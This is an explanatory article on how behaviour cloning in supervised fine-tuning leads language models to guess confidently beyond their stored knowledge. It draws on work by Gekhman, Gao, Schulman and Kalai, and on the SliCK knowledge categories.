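# Behaviour cloning in fine-tuning: why language models answer beyond what they know

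## How a model is taught to answer questions

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers turn one into an assistant by training it on questions paired with curated answers, such as "Where is Benedict located?" and "Hubbard County". In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put this question to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet had any such training. Its replies included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never Hubbard County, which is in Minnesota. What would the model learn if a developer now trained it to reply "Hubbard County"?

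This kind of training is a form of behaviour cloning, which means adjusting a system to make a demonstrator's recorded outputs as probable as possible. Here the demonstrator is Wikidata, the public database used for both the question and the answer, though more often it is a paid annotator or another language model. The model may lack a fact that the demonstrator had, and the training pair does not indicate when this is the case.

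### Pre-training

A model's training begins with pre-training on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as massive and diverse data, running to billions or trillions of examples. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. This reduces the next-token loss, which is −log p averaged over the whole body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text reads "Paris is in France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that token is 0.1 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it would be 4.6. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. The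 model learns facts because they help it predict text, and it gets far more practice on a fact repeated across thousands of pages than on which county a hamlet is in.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a base model may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a remark on the question's importance, since all of these occur in ordinary writing. For example, it might continue "Where is Benedict located?" with "What is its population?", as on a worksheet.

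Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed real outputs from GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked the purpose of a list in some computer code, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one. The researchers picked the prompts to illustrate this fault, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Fortune (2022) described the same problem, saying that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might produce a series of similar phrases.

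A base model can produce the right fact and still make a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

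Researchers can still get answers out of a base model by arranging the text so that an answer is the most likely continuation. Gekhman and colleagues put four other answered questions of the same form before the question about Benedict. The model answered Louisiana and New Mexico when they took the most probable token at each step, and Washington and Texas when they sampled tokens according to their probabilities. So the model was guessing before anyone fine-tuned it, at least when the prompt gave only answered questions as examples, and later training isn't needed to explain how the guessing began.

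### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on prompts, each followed by the response the developer wants. The loss function stays the same. For the Benedict pair, training raises the probability of "Hubbard" after the question, and then of "County" after "Hubbard". Since probabilities sum to one, the other continuations together lose the probability that the curated answer gains. They include unwanted continuations, such as further questions, quiz options and the false answer "Louisiana", but also "I don't know".

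After training on thousands of such pairs, a model reliably answers questions. Lambert gave the unfinished sentence about 2006 to Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through SFT and the later stages of training, and it replied with two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. He credits SFT with the basic question-and-answer format and the later stages with much of the polish.

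SFT can work with modest amounts of data. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT, the fine-tuned successor to GPT-3, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT and some 40 contractors to write and rank responses. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the full procedure, including the reinforcement learning described below, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. The company inferred that fine-tuning had a limited ability to teach new capabilities and mostly "unlocks" what GPT-3 already had. If that is right, SFT is poorly suited to teaching facts, yet its training data still includes factual questions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the technical report on a recent model, describes SFT as the first stage after pre-training and lists knowledge-intensive question answering in its data, alongside mathematics, coding and other subjects.

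### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer supplies a question but no answer to copy. The model writes its own reply, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A model that writes "Texas" after the Benedict question can get a low score. In SFT, the model never writes a guess that could be scored, because training only compares the model's probabilities with the curated text.

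Scores can come from human judgements or from an automatic check. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, and used its predictions as the score. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Where a program can check the reply against a known solution, as in mathematics or code, developers can use that check instead of human rankings. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In either case, the score normally covers the whole reply, so the training procedure has to determine which words contributed to it. Goldberg gives this difficulty and the expense of human scoring as reasons why RL is much harder than SFT.

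Whether RL teaches a model to admit ignorance depends on the scoring rule. If "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer such as "Texas", then a guess can never score lower than admitting ignorance and will sometimes score higher.

In current practice, training is more of a loop than the textbook sequence of pre-training, SFT and RL. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese reasoning model, as SFT, RL, SFT again and RL again. The second round of SFT used the best outputs of the model produced by the first round of RL. The demonstrator in that second round is closely related to the model that copies it, so the two should have much the same gaps in their knowledge, whereas a model copying from Wikidata does not share its source's gaps.

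### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

Gekhman and colleagues posed the Benedict question as closed-book question answering, which means the model has to answer from what its weights store, without documents or search. If the prompt included an encyclopaedia entry on Benedict, the same question would test reading comprehension instead.

A hallucination is a false answer stated as fact, such as "Louisiana". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in roughly this sense, for plausible falsehoods. Other papers define it differently, which is often why their figures don't match. In their own experiments, Gekhman and colleagues reserve it for wrong answers to questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. "Louisiana" would not qualify, since the model never had the answer. Ouyang and colleagues use it for invented material in "closed-domain"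 tasks such as summarising, where the reply should contain only information from the input. They report a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. Closed-book questions are nearly the opposite of closed-domain tasks, despite the similar name, because the prompt contains none of the information the model needs. The improvement from 41% to 21% is therefore no evidence about Benedict either way.

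Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known. Models often fail to abstain even when asked to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Calibration means that confidence matches the frequency of being right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model's confidence may be stated in words or implied by the probability it assigns to its reply. Kalai and colleagues show why pre-training tends to produce a form of calibration. If a model systematically put too much probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training to minimise the loss tends to make that correction.

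OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes two charts of calibration on multiple-choice questions. They show that the pre-trained model is well calibrated and that the model after reinforcement learning is less so. Supervised fine-tuning normally comes between those two points, so the charts don't show which stage made calibration worse.

A calibrated model can still hallucinate. It might give "Louisiana" a probability of 6%, be right about such answers 6% of the time, and still output "Louisiana" without showing the user any sign of its low confidence. Calibration helps the user only if low confidence leads to an abstention or a hedge.

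### Ignorance, misconception and lying

"Louisiana" looks like a guess. PaLM 2-S gave different states, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates, whereas a model with a definite association, even a mistaken one, would be expected to repeat itself. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors of this sort come with pre-training as it is now done. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate should be roughly at least the share of facts that occur only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong. A hamlet's county is nearly as arbitrary, though neighbouring place names give hints.

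Suppose instead that a popular website had placed Benedict in Louisiana and hundreds of others had copied the mistake. Next-token loss trains a model to predict whatever people wrote, so it would probably learn to give the wrong state consistently. OpenAI calls such copied errors "imitative falsehoods" and reports them separately from made-up facts. Teaching a model to abstain when it has nothing stored would not correct these errors, because the model has stored the misconception. Kalai and colleagues note that training after the base-model stage reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

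A model would be lying only if it had "Hubbard County" available as its answer and gave "Louisiana" anyway. That is difficult to detect. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a test of honesty would have to compare a model's output with its "belief" about the correct output. They had no way to read that belief, so they measured whether the model's statements were true. Goldberg writes that supervised training teaches a model to "lie", but he describes a model answering without knowledge, which is better called guessing.

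### What the Benedict pair could teach

Gekhman and colleagues describe two possible effects of training a model on an answer that is new to it. The model may learn the fact, and afterwards place Benedict in Hubbard County. Or it may learn to produce an answer of the right kind, here a place name, whether or not it has the relevant fact.

Rough arithmetic shows how both could happen under the same loss. Suppose the untrained model gives "Hubbard County" a probability of one in a million, because it gives most of its probability to the names of states. The loss on the pair is then 13.8. If training teaches the model only that such questions call for an American county, and the model spreads its probability evenly over the roughly 3,100 counties, the loss falls to about 8.0, even though the model has learned nothing about Benedict. To bring the loss close to zero, the model also has to learn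 that Benedict is in Hubbard County. The starting probability is invented, and real training may not happen in two separate steps.

Questions about other hamlets would distinguish the two outcomes. A model that had only stored the fact would do better on Benedict but behave as before when a user asked about another hamlet. A model that had picked up the habit would name a county for that hamlet too, and would no longer need four worked examples before the question. Goldberg considers the first outcome harmless but of little use, since developers want fine-tuning to carry over to questions outside the training set. He argues that when the model did not know the training answer, the behaviour that carries over is making things up. Gekhman and colleagues treat this as a conjecture that needs testing. A model could also store the county and acquire the habit in the same round of training.

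## The argument that copying answers teaches guessing

The worry that training a model to reply "Hubbard County" will teach it to make up counties came before the experiments that test it. It began as a general argument about imitation that requires only a little probability theory.

### The behaviour cloning objective

Behaviour cloning suits any task for which a record of an expert's actions exists, such as driving a car, guiding a robot arm or writing text messages. Stanford's *Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard form. The record consists of situations x, each paired with the action a that the expert took. The learner has adjustable weights θ and assigns a probability π_θ(a|x) to every possible action. Training searches for the weights that maximise

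Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. For a language model, x is the question and a is the whole curated answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is the loss used in SFT with its sign reversed.

Suppose the same situation comes up many times, and the expert takes one action 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. The sum, which doesn't include the expert's reasons, is largest when the learner gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the best clone reproduces how often the expert took each action, given what the learner can see.

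### Gao's argument

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, worked out what follows when the expert knows more than the learner, in a 2021 blog post called *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the model does not. The frequencies that the best clone reproduces are then

P(a|x) = Σₕ P(a|x, h) P(h|x)

Here P(h|x) is the probability of each possible value of h given x, the information the model has, and P(a|x, h) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a after seeing both x and h. Drawing an action from the left-hand side is equivalent to picking a value of h at random according to P(h|x), then acting as the demonstrator would have acted on seeing it. The model does not have to carry out these steps internally for its outputs to have the same distribution.

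The problem arises in the second step. A demonstrator who has seen h acts without hesitation, so the clone also acts without hesitation, but on a value it has, in effect, made up. In Gao's example, a person with good common sense rarely needs to ask questions about it, and a clone of that person asks just as rarely, although it knows less and should ask more. He adds that a developer who tries to supply all the relevant context but forgets one item gets no warning, because the clone guesses the missing item and continues.

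The missing h can be an ability rather than a piece of information. Gao points out that a model worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic would use a calculator too rarely, even if both saw the same numbers. Letter counting is another example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A person could answer from the prompt alone, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". Copying the definite answers of people who can see the letters would not help it count them.

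Paul Christiano had raised a related difficulty in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and a robot that needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock the pile over much as a person does. On many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because the person sometimes fails but never succeeds slowly. The trainer wants a slow success, but the demonstrations don't include one. Similarly, "probably Hubbard County, but I'm not sure" would be the right answer for the model to give, but a demonstrator who had just looked the county up would never write it.

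### Four candidate answers

For a factual question, the demonstrator and the model see the same words, and h is the fact itself, such as which county a hamlet is in. Because the hamlet is in only one county, P(h|x) describes how often each answer would be right over many questions about which the model has equally good evidence.

Suppose a user asks for the county of a hamlet in northern Minnesota, and the model's stored knowledge gives Hubbard a probability of 0.4, Cass 0.3, Becker 0.2 and Wadena 0.1. Suppose too that these probabilities are calibrated, and that the demonstrator knew the county of every such hamlet and always named it. Then P(a|x, h) is 1 for the true county and 0 for anything else, so the sum returns the model's four probabilities and assigns zero to "I don't know".

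If the model samples its answer, it draws the true county 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30). If it always gives its top answer, it is right 40% of the time. In both cases it answers every question, and most of its answers are false. A reader sees "Cass County" stated in the same flat form whether it is true or not.

The clone's average loss on these questions is 1.28. If it kept a tenth of its probability for "I don't know" and scaled down the probabilities of the four counties to make room, its average loss would be 1.39. Training on each question of this kind therefore lowers the probability of abstaining, which is why abstention does not survive.

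Adding a demonstrator who sometimes abstains helps less than one might hope. Suppose the demonstrator has forgotten one county in ten, with no detectable pattern, and writes "I don't know" for those. When sampling, the best clone now abstains 10% of the time, answers correctly 27% of the time and answers falsely 63% of the time. If it always takes its most probable reply, it never abstains, because "Hubbard" has a probability of 0.36 and "I don't know" only 0.10. The 10% reflects the demonstrator's memory, so the clone abstains just as often on hamlets it knows. Abstention transfers properly only when the demonstrator's ignorance follows a pattern visible in the question. For example, a clone could learn to decline questions like what Julius Caesar ate on his tenth birthday, which nobody knows.

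Gao also considers the opposite case, in which the demonstrator knows less than the model. A clone of such a demonstrator would gather information it has no use for, then discard it to make decisions as bad as the demonstrator's. In question answering, this leads to over-abstention. If the demonstrator writes "I don't know" for half of the hamlets whose counties the model has stored, the clone will withhold half of the counties it knows. Gao thinks this is less dangerous than overconfidence, though it wastes the model's abilities and could mislead developers about what the model can do. One model can show both faults, since a demonstrator may know more than the model about Minnesota and less about organic chemistry.

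### Unequal observation and compounding errors

Robotics researchers already had a name for the situation Gao describes. The Stanford slides call it a mismatch in observability between expert and agent. In their example, someone receives the text "Hi, how are you?" and replies "Great, how was the basketball game last weekend?" The reply makes sense from a person who knew about the game. A model given only the greeting cannot imitate it accurately, and will presumably produce questions about games that never took place. The slides suggest either giving the learner more context or recording the expert with no more information than the learner will have. For factual questions, the second suggestion would mean copying answers from someone who knows no more than the model.

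Recent work on language models has repeated the same calculation for self-distillation, in which a copy of a model that can see a reference solution teaches a copy that cannot. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much the reference helps on reasoning problems, starting from partial solutions that had gone wrong. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, the teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. An unrelated reference gave 32%, so the advantage came from the content of the reference and not from extra text in the prompt. The paper proves that the student's best fit is the teacher's behaviour averaged over the references that the teacher might have seen, and that no further training of the student can remove the remaining loss. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this technique, distinguishes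 privileged information that a student can reconstruct for itself at test time, which is safe, from information that it would have to presuppose or memorise. A proof strategy may be of the first kind, while the county of an obscure hamlet is of the second.

Behaviour cloning is better known for a different weakness, in which small errors lead to larger ones. When a cloned driver makes a small steering error, the car reaches a position that the expert never visited. The demonstrations don't cover that position, so the driver makes a larger error. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) re-examines the common belief that the number of demonstrations needed to limit this drift grows with the square of the task's length. The hamlet question involves no drift, because the model can go wrong on the first word of a two-word answer, to a question just like those it trained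 on.

The remedies differ too. The standard method for correcting drift, DAgger, lets the learner act and then has the expert give the correct action for each situation the learner reached. Its advantage disappears as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) contrast this with errors caused by hidden information, which persist however expressive the model is and however much data it has.

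### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Ortega and colleagues focus mainly on what happens after the guess. They describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told which box holds the prize always opens that box. A model trained on records of these games, but never told where the prize is, gives each box a probability of one half. This is the same sum as Gao's, with the position of the prize as h.

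Now the model opens box 1. In all of its records, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. If it treats its own choice like any other recorded choice, it will predict with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the true chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To calculate the chance correctly, the model must treat its own action as an intervention, an event that it caused and that therefore carries no information about where the prize is.

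They also simulated a machine with five levers. The best lever gave a reward 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and the expert being imitated chose the best one with probability 0.6. When the imitator treated its own past choices as evidence, in one run of twenty pulls it settled almost at once on a poor lever and stayed there, collecting five rewards. In another run it found the best lever, and in a third it kept mostly to a different poor one. When it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best lever in all three printed runs. Three runs of each kind are weak statistical evidence, but the calculation behind them holds in general.

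Guessing was not the mistake in the second set of runs. Thompson sampling, a respected method of exploration, also involves picking a hypothesis at random and acting on it as an expert would. It works because the result of each lever pull provides evidence about the guess. A model answering questions from memory gets no such feedback. After writing that Benedict is in Louisiana, it continues from text that looks as if it was written by someone who knew, so it may easily go on to name a Louisiana parish. Ortega and colleagues say this danger fades when the rest of the conversation contains enough information to settle the hidden facts.

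### Stored facts and fine-tuning

Gao's argument applies to any learner that imitates a better-informed demonstrator. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version specific to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk on truthfulness. According to The Decoder, Schulman describes a pre-trained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts such as the link between Star Wars and science fiction. In his account, fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on those facts and outputs words.

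A training question might ask for the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph already holds that fact, training on the pair only teaches the model to find the fact and state it. Another question might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the graph lacks the title, the model can't produce it by reading out stored facts, so training favours answering whether or not the fact is stored. In Schulman's account, this teaches the model to make answers up, even though the answer in the data is correct. He also says that training on incorrect answers can teach a model to withhold information.

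This picture is greatly simplified. A model's weights contain no list of facts that a developer could check, and a model may give a fact under one wording of a question but not another. Schulman's practical point still holds, because the people who write training answers do not know what the model has stored. He saw the same problem in the then-popular practice of training small open models on ChatGPT's replies, and predicted that it would make those models hallucinate more.

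Goldberg set out Schulman's argument in writing and limited it to requests for facts from the model's own memory. Copying human examples does no harm of this kind when a user asks for a summary of a supplied document, because the answer is in the prompt, or when a user wants a story, because the model is supposed to invent one. For factual questions, he says the effect of training depends on whether the model knows the answer. If it does, training ties the question to the stored fact, and the model can learn to do the same for other questions. If it doesn't, the model can generalise only by making things up, as described above.

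Goldberg applied this argument to training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one that has learned to abstain. The weaker model will copy answers to questions it cannot answer. It may also copy refusals to questions it can answer, because the refusals reflect the limits of the stronger model's knowledge.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the three versions make one argument about question answering:

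1. Before fine-tuning, the model has a usable knowledge boundary: there are questions it can answer and questions it cannot, and something in its internal state differs between them.
2. The curated answers cross that boundary, because whoever wrote them knew things the model does not.
3. Training raises the probability of each curated answer whether or not the model knew it.
4. What carries over to new questions is the act of answering, and not a rule of answering only when the fact is there.
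5. So the fine-tuned model answers questions on the far side of its boundary, and most of those answers are false.

The argument depends on its first step, Schulman's claim that language models can, at least for simple questions, estimate whether they know the answer. If nothing inside the model distinguished the question about Benedict from the one about Paris, no training data could teach it to answer one and decline the other, and the curated answers would not be the cause of that failure.

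Given such a signal, the model might learn from its training data either to always answer or to answer only when the signal indicates that it knows the answer. On pairs that the model already knows, both rules produce the curated answer, so training favours neither. On a pair that it does not know, the second rule produces "I don't know", and training lowers the probability of that reply. Training on unknown examples therefore favours the first rule. Removing them would remove this pressure but would not teach caution, because the data would then contain no examples of what to do when the model does not know the answer.

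The mathematics does not guarantee the fourth step, because the training loss depends only on the training questions, and models that do equally well on those can behave differently on others.

### Calibrated probabilities and confident sentences

One objection to the title of Gao's post is that the logarithmic loss should not produce a miscalibrated model, because it penalises overconfidence heavily. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the true probability. Suppose Hubbard County is right in 40% of cases like the one above. On the question of whether the county is Hubbard, a model that gives it a probability of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.42.

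The best clone in the four-county example has perfectly calibrated token probabilities. It gives Hubbard a probability of 0.4, and Hubbard is right 40% of the time. But its sentences should include the word "probably" only as often as the demonstrator's did, which is almost never if the demonstrator looked everything up. A developer can see the model's uncertainty in the token probabilities, but a user normally cannot. A user could recover some of it by asking the same question several times and seeing whether the answers vary, unless the developer has set the model to give its top answer every time.

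Gao is right that behaviour cloning gives a model no incentive to match its words and actions to its own knowledge, but the claim that it makes the underlying probabilities overconfident would need further support. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* even predicts that copying a teacher that has much more information can leave the student more uncertain, because the average of many confident teachers' predictions is itself spread out.

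Fine-tuning can still make a model overconfident, because a proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only at the optimum and for questions like those in the training data. Fine-tuning sets are small compared with pre-training sets, and each question usually comes with a single answer. A model that goes over such a set several times can push the probability of every training answer towards 1, and may become overconfident on other questions too. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) examines models trained on one sampled response per prompt from a teacher model. It finds that these students tend to produce a narrower range of responses than the teacher, across a wide range of settings for how random the teacher's responses were. This doesn't show that the students are wrong, since they are compared with the teacher and not with the truth. But a student that has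 seen only one of several possible replies has little evidence that there were others.

### Storing the fact instead

A commenter on Goldberg's essay objected instead that Schulman's picture assumes light fine-tuning, which adjusts only the last few layers of the network and leaves the stored facts alone. Developers often adjust all the weights. Training on "Solo" would then add the title to the graph, much as pre-training does, and the model's later answer of "Solo" would be truthful. Another commenter agreed that developers want to raise the probability of "Solo", and asked why changing only the last layers should leave the model's knowledge untouched.

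The objection is right about the training question. The third step doesn't prevent the model from learning the fact, and if the model answers "Solo" after enough repetitions, there is no error to correct. But users mostly ask about things that are not in the fine-tuning data. Learning the title of one spin-off film doesn't teach the model the titles of others, so if the habit of answering has carried over, the model will still guess when asked about those.

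The arithmetic on the Benedict pair also gives some reason to expect a model to learn the habit before the facts. Storing the counties of a thousand hamlets takes a thousand separate associations, each trained by only one pair, whereas a general shift towards county names lowers the loss on every pair at once. This is only a plausibility argument, because how quickly a real network learns either depends on its size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

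The five steps apply to facts that have to be learned one at a time. Knowledge that follows a pattern is different, because a model can learn a general procedure from examples it did not already know. A model trained on unfamiliar sums, for instance, can learn both to answer new sums and to get them right. One commenter on the essay described second-hand how fine-tuning had apparently improved a model's addition of long numbers.

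### Guessing before fine-tuning

Pre-training probably also teaches a model to make things up, although the reader who compared fine-tuning all the weights to pre-training assumed that it doesn't. Pre-training is imitation of people too, and most people write about what they know, so Gao's calculation also applies to it, as he says of GPT-3.

Kalai and colleagues put a lower limit on how often a base model errs. They start from an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid: given a plausible text, say whether it is true. Half of the test texts are true ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from the set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and otherwise rejects it. Writing V for the set of true texts,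 they prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid mistake rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how much of its output the model places above the threshold and how much of the real text lies there.

The proof considers the two mistakes the judge can make. The first is accepting a false text. Every false text above the threshold has a probability greater than 1/|E|, so the model generates such texts at least as often as someone picking errors at random would. The second is rejecting a true text. If much of the real text falls below the threshold, about the same share of a calibrated model's output must fall there too. The true texts below the threshold have a small total probability, at most |V|/|E|, so nearly all of this output is false. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake concerns half of the test.

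Birthdays are like the four-county example with more candidates, and they show how close the limit can be to the real error rate. Suppose the model has never seen the birthdays of a certain group of people, and the text it is trained to predict always states a date for them. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two true responses, the right date and "I don't know", which Kalai and colleagues count as valid. A calibrated model with no information gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong on half the test. The limit is therefore 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

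The rule about facts that occur only once, described earlier, follows from the same reasoning. If a fifth of the facts in a sample occur only once, then about a fifth of the probability belongs to facts that are not in the sample. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which are not always small. With a fifth of the facts occurring once and perfect calibration, a sample of a hundred million birthday statements guarantees an error rate of at least about 18%, but a sample of one million guarantees only about 8%. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text is full of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to have error rates above this minimum.

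A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large. The training text usually states a date, so a model that never does so is badly miscalibrated as a predictor of that text. Similarly, the best clone cannot abstain more often than its demonstrator. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already noted that training after the base-model stage tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and Vempala said in a talk on the work that later training could in principle reduce it to zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), the version that *Nature* published in May 2026, keeps the claim that next-word prediction creates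 statistical pressure towards hallucination.

If the base model already guesses, fine-tuning can change how often it gives a false answer, but cannot have created its tendency to name a plausible county when it lacks the fact. For example, a base model given the bare question might name one of the four counties 70% of the time, and otherwise write another question or a remark about maps. If it samples its answers, 49% of its replies are false. After cloning, it always names a county, and 70% of its replies are false. Its answers are as accurate as before, so false replies increase only because it answers more often. The increase could be close to zero if the baseline is instead a base model whose prompt already contains several answered questions, because that model guesses readily.

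Fine-tuning could also teach a model to use whatever signal it has of its own ignorance. According to the five-step argument, unknown examples fail to teach this or make the problem worse. Testing that claim requires comparing two fine-tuned copies of one base model, rather than measuring the base model's error rate. Both copies are trained on equal numbers of questions in the same format, one with answers the base model already knew and the other with answers it did not. Both inherit the same guessing from pre-training, so if the second gives more false answers to questions new to both, the unknown examples are responsible. The comparison alone would not show whether those examples taught a habit of guessing or damaged facts the model had stored. It also requires a way to determine which answers a particular model knows.

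## What it means for a model to know an answer

Asking a model once where Benedict is doesn't reliably show whether it knows. Its answer can change with chance and with the examples in its prompt, and a right answer may be a lucky guess. Researchers have therefore proposed several other tests. Some count right answers over many attempts, some have the model assess an answer, and some look for signals inside the network. These tests often give different results for the same fact.

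The first step of the argument also requires a signal that the model itself could use. Sorting the training questions is not enough, because a researcher who has the correct answers can do that even if the model has no such signal.

### Counting right answers

Gekhman and colleagues sorted their questions with a method they named SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). It uses P_Correct, an estimate of how likely a model is to answer correctly when the examples in the prompt vary at random. For each question, they made ten prompts, each containing four other questions of the same form with their answers. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, which uses the most probable token at every step. They also took 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which still involves chance but favours the more probable tokens.

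This gives 170 answers per question, ten greedy and 160 sampled. P_Correct is the fraction of answers that are right, calculated separately for the greedy and sampled answers. The two values together determine which of four categories the question belongs to.

| Category | P_Correct, greedy | P_Correct, sampled | Example and right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 1 | any value | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
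| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 | any value | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0 | above 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

PaLM 2-S named Ernest Holmes in every greedy answer. For Toledo District, in Belize, its greedy answers included both Punta Gorda and Belmopan, the national capital. For Scott McGrew, they included film director and actor, and the model answered "journalist" only in sampling. Gekhman and colleagues count all three as Known, reasoning that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

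The categories predict later performance. After a short round of fine-tuning on all four categories in their natural proportions, the model correctly answered 98% of HighlyKnown test questions, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. The sharpest drop is between MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown, although both count as Known. A developer who wanted to know which questions the model can answer dependably might count only HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions as known.

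Whether a question is labelled "Unknown" also depends on how many answers are sampled. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing the right answer, all 160 will miss it about 20% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the model could answer more of the questions labelled Unknown when the labels were based on fewer than ten prompts.

### Knowing and being certain

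*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller test of the same kind, with one greedy and five sampled answers per question. It tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters on two public sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models gave a mix of right and wrong answers to less than 6% of the questions, whereas SliCK put 40% of its questions in the two middle categories. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differ, and six answers also leave fewer chances for mixed results than SliCK's 170.

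The researchers then took the questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the text around them. A Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt asked for replies grounded in facts and precision. Between 4% and 14% of the supposedly known answers became wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the style of prompt.

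Simhi and colleagues call these errors hallucinations despite knowledge. Another reading is that the model knew the answer less reliably than six answers suggested, since SliCK would class such a question as MaybeKnown if the new prompt were one of its ten. To support their reading, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it runs. The vector was the average difference between the model's states when it answered correctly and when it answered incorrectly. It contains no facts about the question, so it should help only where the model has stored the answer. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones. This suggests that the two kinds of error differ, though steering failed to correct most errors of either kind. The corrections on unknown questions could be due to luck, or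 to stored facts that six attempts had missed.

A model can be certain of a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by how much repeated answers differed in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were classed as certain, and many right answers were classed as uncertain. Having the model abstain when the probability is low would therefore let some of the errors through and block some correct answers.

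Certainty was an even poorer guide after further training. About a fifth of these errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

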